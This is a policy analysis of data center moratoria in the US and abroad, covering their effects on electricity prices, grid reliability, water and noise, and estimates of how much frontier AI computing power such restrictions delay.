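In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used a regression to separate the effects of several possible causes on the average prices customers paid in each state. From 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew most and generally rose in states where it shrank. The relationship between load growth and prices was among the most stable in the analysis, according to the American Public Power Association's account. Utilities were spending heavily to replace old equipment, and higher sales spread that cost over more kilowatt-hours.

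The laboratory's work covers growth in electricity use from all causes. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) looks specifically at data centers. Comparing states directly could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap. To isolate the effect of data centers, the researchers used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow the interstates and data centers follow the cables, but an old road plan shouldn't directly affect today's electricity prices.

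One study estimates that 10 percent more data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 0.4 percent. Capacity in the average customer's state grew 160 percent from 2019 to 2024, which by that estimate cut prices by 6 percent. The study's separate estimate for those years alone is about half as large, implying a cut of around 3 percent.

Even the lower figure is less certain than it looks. A state's planned highway mileage never changes, so the method can only compare different states in the same region. A state with long highways may have cheap power for other reasons, such as plenty of open land. When the researchers compared each state with itself over time, the effect was close to zero. The lead author also works for EPRI, a research institute funded by utilities. The safer conclusion is that data centers did not generally raise residential rates before 2025.

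The Berkeley and PJM findings are compatible because they mostly cover different periods. PJM's first high capacity price took effect in June 2025, after the Berkeley data end. The grid also had more spare capacity before then. Watten and colleagues' theory predicts falling prices only if companies can build new capacity freely, and they warn that backlogs for gas turbines and transformers could reverse the effect. According to Rivera Rivota and colleagues, residential prices rose at more than twice the rate of inflation in 2025, after roughly tracking it for five years. Prices rose even in Virginia and Texas, where inflation-adjusted prices had been falling. But storms, wildfire costs, gas prices and worn-out equipment also contributed, and wildfire spending alone adds roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in California.

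In *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (2025), Ryan Wiser, who led the Berkeley study, said of the outlook, "It could go either way." County officials in Maryland have a good basis for citing household bills, but those in states with spare capacity have little.

### Who should pay, and whether a pause helps

A county in PJM can do very little about the capacity price, even if it is right about the cause. PJM's latest forecast includes 16,436 MW of data center growth. Refusing a 600 MW campus would remove less than 4 percent of that, and possibly none if the developer moved elsewhere in the region. A pause across all of PJM could lower prices at the next auction, because so much of the cost comes from unbuilt sites, but no single state can impose one.

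Tariffs for large customers can protect other customers from the cost of power lines and substations built for data centers, but they don't stop data centers from pushing up the wholesale price of power for everyone else. Ohio's tariff, for example, keeps other customers from paying for equipment that a data center orders and then doesn't use. Oregon requires utilities to charge data centers a separate rate. Delaware paused new connections above 25 MW while it wrote a tariff, which is a sensible use of a moratorium because the pause gave the state time to finish a specific task.

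In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) simulated the Texas grid with 371 announced data centers that would draw 38.9 GW by 2030. In the simulation, the data centers raised residential costs from May to October by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather year used. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges for the other 32 percent.

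The model also allows a rough comparison between refusing data centers and changing how they get power:

| Texas scenario | Wholesale part of the increase |
|---|---|
| All announced data centers, new gas plants only at existing plant sites | 1.12 cents |
| Half of the announced data centers, same limit on gas plants | 0.71 cents |
| All announced data centers, new gas plants allowed beside them | 0.46 cents |

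Letting companies build gas plants next to the data centers reduced the wholesale effect more than halving the number of data centers did, and the total increase fell to 0.92 cents. This remedy would burden the neighbors, because the simulation put new gas plants at 44 of the 51 grid locations with data centers. The simulation assumes that developers finish every announced project, which few people in Texas expect.

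Monitoring Analytics proposes a similar remedy for PJM in *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026). Data centers that were not running by June 1, 2026, would leave the ordinary capacity auction. Each would sign a 15-year contract with a new power plant in its part of the grid, or buy such a contract through a separate auction for sites of 5 MW or more. The plant's output would have to match the data center's demand hour by hour, so solar panels alone would not qualify. A site that did neither could still connect but would have to accept curtailment. The proposal resembles Ireland's generation requirement, but the data center and the plant would also carry all the risk if either was not built.

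Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive that the companies behind the Ratepayer Protection Pledge cannot keep their promise under PJM's current rules and that a separate auction is the only way to keep it. PJM's staff preferred a one-time purchase of about 6.8 GW to fill the latest shortfall. The monitor says that purchase would leave other customers with the risk that expected data centers never arrive.

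A separate auction would therefore do more for electricity bills than a county moratorium, and it would let companies that can supply their own power continue. It might not be faster for them, because gas turbines are on back order and a developer could wait longer for a power plant than for a typical 12-month moratorium to end.

### Reserve margins

A grid operator needs more power plants than it expects to use, because some will break down and forecasts can be wrong. The reserve margin is this extra capacity as a percentage of expected peak demand. PJM's target is about 20 percent, or about 31 GW of spare capacity for the 156 GW peak it forecast for summer 2026. PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* explains that the target follows a "1-in-10" standard, under which the operator should expect to run short of power about once in ten years.

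PJM no longer buys enough capacity to meet its reserve target. Howland reports that the shortfall grew from about 210 MW in the 2026/2027 auction to 6,520 MW in the next one. Missing the target makes blackouts more likely during extreme weather or when several plants fail together, but it doesn't mean they are imminent, since most of the reserve is still there.

Part of the shortage exists only in forecasts. After the 2027/2028 auction, PJM cut its estimate of that summer's peak by 4.4 GW, equal to two thirds of the auction's shortfall, according to the R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*. The comparison is imperfect because the auction mainly concerned the winter peak. PJM had started to ask for evidence of financial commitment before counting a project in its forecast. The following auction still ended about 6.8 GW short, so better forecasting hasn't eliminated the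 shortage.

A region-wide pause on new connections would help with a shortage of reserves, because demand would stop growing while companies built more power plants. But the shortage matters only in the few hours when the grid is under most strain, and a pause would also keep new data centers off the grid the rest of the time. PJM's alternative, "Connect and Manage", lets a data center connect without bringing new supply if it agrees to be cut off or switch to its own generators in an emergency.

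An operator that shut down for 88 hours a year would lose about 1 percent of its computing time, while one blocked by a one-year moratorium would lose all of it for that year. Flexible demand therefore causes a far smaller loss of computing time, provided the operator can stop when told to. Stopping is easier for a training run, which can save its progress and resume, than for a service with users waiting.

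### The morning of July 22, 2026

Data centers can also threaten the grid by disconnecting from it too quickly. On July 22, 2026, protective equipment correctly disconnected a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia after a mechanical failure. About 3,800 MW of demand then switched to backup power, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a PJM presentation (Wharton, 2026). It was the largest such event PJM had ever had, and the demand involved was almost twice the 2,000 MW of data centers that Ireland's grid operator has under contract.

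As in Ireland, data centers switch to backup supply when a fault disturbs the voltage, and many use similar settings, so they disconnect at the same time. The lost demand raises the grid's frequency, and voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. On July 22 the first group of data centers to disconnect cut demand on the grid by 2,970 MW, and the American Public Power Association reports that the resulting high voltage caused a second drop in demand.

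PJM brought the system back into balance within nine minutes, well inside the 30 that the rules allow, and reported no effect on reliability. The trend is still worrying. Two earlier events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, had each involved about 1,500 MW. Operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a big power plant, but NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* notes that they have not traditionally planned for losing this much demand at once. (NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid.)

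Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centers, "we feel they are disconnecting too early", according to PJM. The direct remedy is a ride-through rule requiring them to stay connected through brief, ordinary voltage disturbances. A moratorium would stop the problem from growing but would not change the 3,800 MW that caused this event. A ride-through rule can also cover existing sites, though some may need new settings or equipment.

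### Water at the site and at the power plant

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and evaporating water is a cheap way to remove it. A kilowatt-hour of heat can evaporate at most about 1.5 liters of water, so a 100 MW site that ran at full power and removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 3.5 million liters a day.

The approvals in Johor fit that estimate. The state's 19 data centers are approved to use a combined 21.3 million liters a day. If the state has roughly 875 MW of data centers, that is about 24,000 liters per megawatt, or 70 percent of the physical limit. Johor officials' earlier claim that low-tier sites could use 50 million liters a day is much harder to believe, because a site would have to draw about 1,400 MW to evaporate that much, more than all of Johor's data centers together.

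Generating the electricity can also use water. A nuclear or coal plant turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so with evaporative cooling towers it can evaporate up to 3 liters for every kilowatt-hour it sells. Supplying the 100 MW site could therefore take up to 7 million liters a day, twice what the site itself evaporates. An efficient gas plant needs less than a third as much, and wind turbines and solar panels need almost none. The power plant's water may come from a river hundreds of kilometers away, where the county that approves the data center has no say, so residents can learn little about their own supply from a total that combines both uses.

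The same 3.5 million liters a day can be trivial or overwhelming:

- **In a city of a million people**, it is about 1 percent of household use, at 310 liters per person per day.
- **On a desert farm**, it would irrigate roughly 210 acres of alfalfa, assuming the crop needs five feet of water a year.
- **In a town of 1,500**, about the size of Palo, Iowa, it is more than seven times what all the households use.

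National totals don't show how much the effects of data centers' water use vary from place to place. Even if every US data center had removed all its heat by evaporation in 2023, together they would have used about as much water as 2.3 million people, less than 1 percent of the population, use at home. But a town's wells or treatment plant may be unable to supply a new data center that needs several times as much water as the whole town uses.

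A cooling standard can solve most of the water problem without a moratorium. A local government can require air cooling, closed loops that reuse the same water, or treated wastewater in place of drinking water. Air cooling uses more electricity, which may increase water use at power plants, but the trade is usually worthwhile. If air cooling added 10 MW to the 100 MW site's demand, a power plant that uses a lot of water would evaporate at most about 700,000 extra liters a day, while the site would save 3.5 million. However, the extra demand would come on hot afternoons, when the grid is often short of power.

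A pause makes more sense where a water system has a known limit and a planned expansion date, as in southern Johor. Even there, the limit is a reason to refuse only the sites that need the water.

### Noise and backup generators

Noise is the complaint best suited to local control, because only the neighbors hear it. Cooling fans run day and night, so a site can be quieter than a highway and still keep people awake. Sound from a compact source drops by roughly 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so moving equipment from 100 to 400 meters away reduces it by about 12 decibels. A county can require that distance, or set a nighttime limit at the property line and measure the noise after the site opens. A short moratorium is useful if the county has no such rule yet, but it has little purpose once the rule exists and does nothing for people who already live beside a noisy site.

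Diesel generators normally run only during tests and power failures, so their total emissions can be small even though the exhaust is unpleasant and unhealthy for people nearby. Flexible demand could increase those emissions if data centers respond to grid emergencies by starting their generators. This would help prevent blackouts across the region but worsen local air pollution, probably on hot days when the air is already bad. Regulators could avoid this by requiring operators to reduce their computing or use batteries, or by allowing only generators with modern exhaust controls. These conditions belong in the air permit and the grid connection agreement, and they would cost a developer much less than a year's delay.

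## How much frontier computing power the restrictions remove

Local restrictions have delayed only a few percent of the data center capacity due to open in the United States in 2027, and the leading AI developers have probably lost a smaller share. State pauses, especially the one in Texas, could have a larger effect from 2028. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Instrument | Size threshold | Duration | Exempt | Capacity withheld | Where it went |
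|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | Refusal of grid connections | None | November 2021 to December 2025 | Existing contracts | Unknown | At least one project tried County Mayo |
| Amsterdam | Zoning | 2,000 m² and 5 MVA for the current ban | Pause in 2019, cap from 2020, ban from 2025 | Earlier projects, about 350 MVA | Little that is visible | Growth continued elsewhere in the Netherlands |
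| Singapore | Control of state land | None | Pause from 2019 to 2022, then rationing | Sites already authorized | Roughly 0.8 to 2.4 GW below trend | Partly Johor |
| US cities and counties | Mostly zoning | Varies | Usually 6 to 12 months | Often projects with permits | About 2.3 GW likely delayed | Too early to tell |
| New York | State environmental permits | 50 MW | From July 2026 until a study is finished | Applications already complete, research sites | Nearly 1 GW delayed | Too early to tell |
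| Texas | Grid connections and state permits | None | From August 2026, no end date | Operating sites | A fifth of the US pipeline at risk of delay | Too early to tell |
| Maine | Bill to stop state and local approvals | 20 MW | Until November 2027, but vetoed | None for the mill in Jay | None | Does not apply |
| Federal bill | Ban on building and upgrading | Any AI site "at scale", or over 20 MW with AI hardware | Until Congress passes certain laws | None | None, because it has not passed | Would also ban most chip exports |

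Singapore is the only place where it is possible both to measure the shortfall and to see where the displaced capacity went. In Dublin and Amsterdam, projects whose rights predated the restrictions supplied so much growth that it is hard to tell how much capacity the refusals removed. The US pauses are too recent to tell whether the delayed projects will resume, move or be cancelled.

### Delays in the United States so far

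Most estimates of the US delays come from one research firm, SemiAnalysis. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 5,000 sites for investors, chip companies and cloud companies, and counts only the power available to the computers, not to cooling. The firm compares each project with the rules that apply to it. This is a much better method than counting moratoria, but outsiders can't easily check the forecast because the firm sells it.

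In September 2026 the firm estimated that areas with local restrictions contained about 20 GW of planned capacity, of which only 1.5 GW faced a delay (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). By mid-October the estimate of delayed capacity was 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, and just three projects accounted for all of it (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Most of the other projects already had legal protection or would not need the paused approval until after the moratorium ended. The October figure excludes the Texas pause on permits.

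Even so, 2.3 GW is enough to run about a million of Nvidia's B300 chips. If a B300 does about as much work as a GB200, those chips would equal roughly a sixth of the world's AI computing power in January 2026. The loss looks small only because companies are building so quickly. They expect to bring 38 GW online in the United States in 2027, and the three projects amount to 6 percent of that.

New York's order has delayed nearly 1 GW of data center capacity, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). Davis and Olson also write that the industry may add more than 50 GW in 2027. Their passage is about US development, but Barkin and colleagues give that figure for the whole world. New York's delay is about 2 percent of the projected world additions, or 2.6 percent of the American ones. It may already be part of the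 2.3 GW, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

The order matters much more to New York. DC Byte's *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* puts the state's committed and early-stage projects at more than 2 GW, so the order may have delayed almost half of that capacity. DC Byte also suggests the pause could help the industry later if the state uses it to plan grid connections and settle who pays for them. In that case, some of the lost growth would come back.

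### Turning missing capacity into lost time

A short formula converts missing computing power into a delay. Suppose the total grows by a factor of g each year, so that after t years it is C × gᵗ. If a restriction removes a share s, developers have (1 − s) × C × gᵗ left. They would have had that much anyway d years earlier, when the total was C × gᵗ⁻ᵈ. Setting the two equal gives:

d = ln(1/(1 − s)) ÷ ln(g)

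If computing power triples every year, losing 2 percent of it delays growth by about a week, and losing 50 percent delays it by about 7.6 months. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing power was growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the delays are 6 days and 7 months. OpenAI grew from 0.2 to 1.9 GW in two years, or about 3.1-fold a year, not counting improvements in its chips.

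The gigawatt figures are shares of a year's additions, so they have to be converted to shares of total computing power. When computing power grows 3.3-fold in a year, that year's additions make up about 70 percent of the year-end total (1 − 1/3.3). Losing 6 percent of the additions therefore means losing about 4.2 percent of that total.

Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 GW in 2028, with close to 30 percent of it in Texas. They calculated that states where a candidate for governor was promising a pause had roughly 30 GW scheduled for that year. The next table converts these amounts into delays and includes a slower growth rate as a check.

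| What is missing | Share of the year's US additions | Delay at 3.3-fold growth | Delay at twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's delayed projects, 2027 | 2.6% | 6 days | 7 days |
| All delayed projects in moratorium areas outside the Texas permit pause, 2027 | 6% | 13 days | 16 days |
| Everything due in Texas, 2028 | 30% | 2.4 months | 2.8 months |
| Everything due in states with a pro-pause candidate, 2028 | 48% | 4.1 months | 4.8 months |
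| Everything due nationally in one year | 100% | 12 months | 12 months |

These estimated delays are mostly too long because the calculation excludes sites outside the US and counts delayed capacity as permanently lost. A data center that opens nine months late reduces total computing power only for those nine months, unless the company has also lost its place in the queue for chips.

The formula also assumes that the loss falls evenly on everyone who uses AI chips. The leading developers are likely to lose less than average, because they can outbid other customers for the remaining capacity. Those other customers probably use more than half of the world's AI computing power, so the leading developers could take a lot of capacity from them.

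But the formula understates the effect of a restriction that slows growth year after year. If refusals reduced growth from 3.3-fold to threefold a year, developers would have 25 percent less computing power after three years, a delay of almost three months that would keep getting longer. A delay in computing power does not translate directly into a delay in what AI can do, which also depends on better algorithms.

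### Canceled, delayed and imaginary projects

Counts of blocked or delayed projects suggest a larger effect. Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, counted 45 data centers worth $68 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). It had counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. The second-quarter projects equaled more than half of the large developments the group began tracking that quarter.

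The "blocked or delayed" totals include both projects whose developers wait four months for a hearing and projects whose developers give up. Adding the quarterly totals could also count the same project twice, because a council might delay it in February and reject it in May. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) offers the full report for sale, so most people who repeat the totals are relying on a summary that doesn't separate delayed projects from blocked ones.

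Relae made a narrower count of projects stopped by community opposition. It recorded 16 in the third quarter of 2026, which it values at $64 billion, compared with seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and used zoning bans against four, while developers withdrew the other five. This count is better evidence of real refusals, although a withdrawal can have several causes and the developer may already have another site.

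The dollar values are hard to convert into computing power. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, Relae's $64 billion would pay for about 2.1 GW. If the values leave out the computers, as the estimate for the proposed campus in Janesville, Wisconsin, apparently did, the same money would pay for 6.4 GW. Neither figure accounts for when, or whether, the sites would have opened.

Many of the projects that restrictions stop would not have been built anyway. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) argues that cancellations are concentrated among projects with no financing, no equipment on order and no grid agreement. For example, the developer of Data City, a 5 GW campus, promised to open the first 300 MW in 2026, but the paper found no sign of construction in satellite images and little on the developer's website beyond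 a contact button. Of the more than 410 GW of requests that the Texas grid operator was assessing in April, the paper classifies 311 GW as phantom demand from data centers.

The article responds to a claim that half of the US capacity planned for 2026 would be late or canceled. That claim came from data by Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW in 2026 and found only 5 GW under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. Over six months, Knuhtsen's firm changed its forecast for the big cloud companies' own North American sites by only about 1 percent, and its forecast for rented sites by less than 5 percent. A stable forecast can still be wrong, and the firm has an interest in defending its product against cheaper ones. But its explanation fits what happened in Ohio, where most of the requested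 gigawatts disappeared once applicants had to commit money.

Moratoria also tend to cover places where little construction was expected. Four Indiana counties that adopted them had no data centers, and Maine, whose statewide bill attracted national attention, had less than 5 MW planned.

### How developers adapt

The simplest response to a refusal is to use another site. A map by Davis and Olson shows 539 planned data centers in the continental United States and another 181 under construction. Going from buying land to opening a data center can take more than four years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, but a large company seldom has to start from bare land because many smaller developers already hold land and are looking for a tenant. A refusal in one county mainly raises the value of those developers' sites elsewhere.

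If the obstacle is the grid, a company can generate its own electricity. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect on-site generation to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Developers asking for on-site power typically want it by 2027 or 2028, while grid connections often slip toward 2030. AI companies have also come to accept lower reliability. Meta aims to run many of its AI data centers only 99 percent of the time and without backup generators, which makes a private power plant much cheaper because it needs less spare equipment. By mid-2026 manufacturers had firm orders for 75 GW of on-site power equipment for AI, about 20 GW of it ordered in the second quarter alone, according to SemiAnalysis, though these orders still have to become working power plants.

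Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in New Mexico that belongs to OpenAI's Stargate program, shows how on-site power can fail. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the delay through the official filings:

- The developer applied to run the site on two sets of gas turbines, each just small enough to avoid the stricter air permit for major polluters.
- State regulators found that both could exceed the limit. They postponed their decision and ordered a hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments.
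- The developer switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but need the same gas pipeline.
- The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators then opened a full review of the route.

The firm now expects the site to get its first power in 2029, although Oracle, which will operate it, had promised delivery in the first half of 2027. The delay did not involve a moratorium. At Epoch AI's typical cost, $165 billion would buy as much as 5.5 GW, more than twice the capacity that SemiAnalysis thinks all the local moratoria have delayed. Opponents with a good case against a pipeline may therefore delay more capacity than a county that votes for a moratorium.

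A company that can't get one very large site can train a model across several smaller ones. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several sites in 2023. The sites need fast links because they have to keep exchanging updates to the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-terabit-per-second connection could carry in about 1.6 seconds. That delay is manageable if the sites exchange updates once a minute, but exchanging them every second would keep the chips waiting. Splitting a 1 GW project to stay below New York's 50 MW threshold would take more than 20 sites, so a company would more likely link a few big ones in places that welcome them.

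Operators can also add computing power in existing buildings by replacing the chips. The 1.76-fold gain from replacing H100 chips with GB200s equals nearly six months of growth at 3.3-fold a year. An operator can get that gain only once per generation of chips, and an older building may lack the cooling for the new racks. Local moratoria generally don't restrict chip replacement, though the federal bill would ban upgrades.

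A developer could also keep its largest sites for research and training, and rent ordinary cloud capacity nearer to its users for inference. It could serve fewer users or offer them smaller models. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) instead predicts that a shortage would push companies to spend less on training and more on inference, because inference earns the revenue. It argues that each company could safely cut back on training if its rivals did the same. That might happen under a national limit, but a county moratorium that delays one company's campus gives its rivals no reason to slow down, and the delayed company has a strong reason to protect the computing power for its next model.

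### Building abroad

Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, an essay by Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that companies would respond to a national moratorium by building in other countries. Data centers need land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and only the most advanced chips are hard to find elsewhere, whereas nuclear weapons depend on rare materials that governments can control. Purser shares many of the concerns about AI behind the Sanders bill but calls its method a "double-bank shot", because it regulates buildings to limit computing power and limits computing power to slow AI.

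Her main example is Singapore, whose pause did not stop Amazon, Google and Microsoft from committing billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. She also points to the Gulf states. Analysts expect data center capacity in the Middle East to grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years, and Saudi Arabia has set aside $40 billion for AI. If construction moves to such places, she argues, the United States loses the influence it gets from having the data centers within its borders.

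Purser is probably right about a restriction that covers one city or state, but her figures suggest a different conclusion for the whole country. The Middle East's expected growth of 2.3 GW over five years is about 6 percent of what the United States expects to add in 2027 alone. If the world adds 50 GW that year and the United States 38 GW, all other countries add about 12 GW. They would have to build four times as fast to make up for a halt in American construction. They might manage that eventually, but not in a year or two, because they face the same waits for turbines and transformers.

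The bill's ban on chip exports is meant to close this route. Purser objects that it would use American influence over the chip supply to press demands about labor and the environment that other countries have no reason to accept. She adds that long-lasting export controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips and use them more efficiently. This objection is stronger than the one about buildings, because a country with its own chip industry could ignore a US moratorium. But building that industry takes years too, and people who want to slow AI may consider a delay of several years worthwhile.

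Purser would rather have Congress regulate AI directly, through mandatory tests of the most capable models, a better-funded safety institute and protection for whistleblowers. These measures don't depend on where a company puts its computers. They also wouldn't reduce the amount of computing, so only someone who thinks tested models would be safe enough to keep building could accept them as a substitute for a moratorium.

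### Better algorithms and the computing they need

Even a complete halt to new computing power would not stop AI progress, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If better algorithms tripled what a chip can accomplish each year, then combined with 3.3-fold annual growth in hardware, effective computing power would grow almost tenfold a year. Losing half of the hardware would then set developers back 3.6 months, compared with 7 months if only the hardware were growing.

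The usual reply is that developing better algorithms takes experiments, which need chips. Evidence for this includes Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing. Some new methods also show their full benefit only in large models, so a researcher without a large cluster may not recognize a good idea.

How much this adds depends on how much research slows when chips are scarce. If, as a rough guide, ten times as much experimental computing makes research 2.5 times as productive, losing half of the computing power would slow algorithmic progress by about 24 percent, or nearly three months for each year of shortage. A long national pause should therefore slow AI by considerably more than the simple formula implies.

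Under the same assumption, local moratoria would slow research only slightly. The 2.3 GW of delayed projects represents an estimated 4.2 percent of the computing power, and losing it would slow research by about 1.7 percent, or six days a year. Developers could avoid even that delay by moving chips from less important uses.

The timing of a limit on new chips also matters because companies keep the computers they already have. Stopping growth in 2027 would leave them with far fewer than stopping it in 2029. If AI systems take over more of the research in the meantime, the computers added before a 2029 freeze could do much of the work that the freeze was meant to prevent.

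### Chips, grid queues and money

Many things besides local opposition delay data centers. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) collects reports of shortages of workers and gas turbines, overloaded grids and slow permits, along with a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of the planned capacity may open in the near term. First-time developers are building almost half of the US pipeline, and their projects might well be late even in counties that want them.

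The grid is probably a bigger obstacle than local votes. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that US companies add barely 15 GW a year of generating capacity that grid operators can count on, and factories and homes need some of that too. New data centers alone would need 21 GW in 2026. By 2027, they expect the country to have no spare capacity beyond its required reserves. Waits for gas turbines and large transformers have grown to three or four years, up from about 18 months. Ontiveros and colleagues also describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029. A one-year moratorium does not delay such a project further, because the developer would have spent the year waiting for power anyway.

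The effect of a refusal also depends on whether chips or buildings are in shorter supply. If chips are scarce, a company that loses one building puts them in another, and total computing power stays the same. If buildings are scarce, the chips sit in storage, and every refusal reduces the computing that companies can do. The evidence on which is scarcer is mixed. Chris Bryant, a Bloomberg columnist quoted by The Week, warned that AI companies could end up with more chips than they have places to run them. Asa Fitch of *The Wall Street Journal* found it curious that the chipmakers had not yet complained about such a shortage. If Bryant is right, local refusals will matter more in 2027 and 2028 than before.

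Since November 2026, funding has been another possible cause of delay. A fall in share prices that month wiped out about $3 trillion, and President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. MacCarthy and Klaus think investors were reacting mainly to overspending. They cite an October estimate by Gartner that the industry would spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents AI computing to other companies, fell 17 percent in October, before the election. Anthropic has since reduced the valuation it wants for its stock market listing from $2 trillion to between $1.3 and $1.5 trillion.

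The October losses support their explanation, but the crash came right after the election, so fear of regulation may have contributed. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because a lender already nervous about AI revenue will be more nervous about a campus whose permits a governor has just frozen.

This will make the effects of the moratoria harder to measure. SemiAnalysis published its forecasts for 2027 and 2028 before the crash. If the country adds 45 GW in 2028 instead of 62 GW, opponents of data centers may claim the difference as a success, even though much of it could come from projects that lost their financing. Checking whether construction slowed as much in counties without restrictions would help separate the two causes. The largest developers can fund more of their construction from existing profits, so a credit shortage should first hurt companies that rent out computing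 power, such as CoreWeave. It would still affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on outside investors and rent much of their computing power.

### How broad a restriction would have to be

The restrictions can remove little of the capacity due in 2027. According to Barkin and colleagues, about three quarters of the 33.8 GW planned in the 20 largest state markets was already under construction by November 2026. Only a rule that stopped projects already under construction could remove much of this capacity, and almost none of the measures that have passed or have serious support would do that.

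Most of the capacity due in 2028 still needs approvals, and the November elections put a lot of it in doubt. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, or 41 percent of the US pipeline, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas 2026). Texas accounts for 88.4 GW of that, while Ohio has 21.9 GW not yet under construction and Georgia has 20.2 GW. Thomas expects pauses and new rules, not permanent bans, and considers the 56.7 GW under construction nationwide to be at less risk.

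Developers could still build in other states. If 158.6 GW is 41 percent of the pipeline, those states hold about 228 GW, nearly four times what SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028. Much of that is as speculative as the Texas queue, and few of the sites where work has not begun could be ready in time. A nine-state pause would therefore have its greatest effect in the first year or two, before companies had prepared sites elsewhere.

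The Texas restrictions matter most. *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reported an August 2026 estimate by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, that the state's audit put 20 percent of the US data center pipeline at risk of delay. BloombergNEF made the estimate before the state also stopped issuing environmental permits. The grid operator planned to file its audit on December 10. Governor Greg Abbott, who remains in office until January, could then reopen permitting if the water study was also finished.

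If Abbott doesn't, Gina Hinojosa will inherit the pause. According to Barkin and colleagues, a pause starting in September would last about eight months if it ran through the legislative session, and almost a year if it ran until new laws took effect. It could last longer because Hinojosa would need an agreement with the state senate, which Republicans control by 19 seats to 12.

Oregon has also widened its restrictions. It had already stopped making state land available, and on October 9 it stopped issuing air and water discharge permits until July 1, 2027.

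The size threshold, which legislators often argue about, hardly matters for frontier AI. State bills listed by the Rockefeller Institute use thresholds from 1 MW to 100 MW, and leading developers train their models on campuses larger than 100 MW. Lowering the threshold mostly adds ordinary data centers. For limiting frontier compute, it matters more whether a rule covers on-site power, projects already under way and new chips in old buildings.

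A restriction would seriously limit the largest developers only if they could not make up the loss by outbidding other users. If other users hold half of all AI computing power, the developers could in theory keep all the computing power they would otherwise have had until the total fell to half of what it would otherwise have been. If the total grows 3.3-fold in a year, that would mean stopping about 72 percent of the year's additions. The 13 states that Barkin and colleagues examined, which include Texas but not Virginia, account for 70 percent of the additions expected in 2028. A pause would therefore have to cover roughly those 13 states for a full year, with no projects moving elsewhere, before the developers could no longer make up the loss by outbidding others.

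In practice, the limit would start to constrain developers earlier, because other companies won't sell all their computing power, whatever the price, and even a rich developer can't afford to buy all of it. A year-long moratorium in Texas alone would probably raise the price of computing and delay particular models. But county moratoria would fall far short of a lasting limit, even if several hundred more counties adopted them, unless those counties happened to include most of the places where companies are about to build.

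## Whether public support for moratoria can serve AI safety

Local moratoria remove little frontier compute, but elected bodies adopt them under existing law and voters in both parties support them. Most plans to slow AI lack this legal and public backing, and some people who fear advanced AI hope to use it for their own cause. They can probably win allies this way, but a company can fix most of the public's complaints without changing the models it trains.

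### What moratoria have that AI proposals lack

A county council doesn't have to decide whether AI is dangerous before it pauses data centers. In most states it can use its ordinary powers over land, and residents can vote its members out. On November 3, residents voted against development in 40 of 41 local measures. The public also seems to prefer that state or local governments make these decisions. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2026), 37 percent wanted state governments to decide, 30 percent chose local governments, and 25 percent chose the federal government.

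Proposals to slow AI have a weaker record. The 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training did not lead to one. The think tank report *Toward a Federal Framework* (CSIS, 2026) found that the most demanding state AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed preempting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call (2026).

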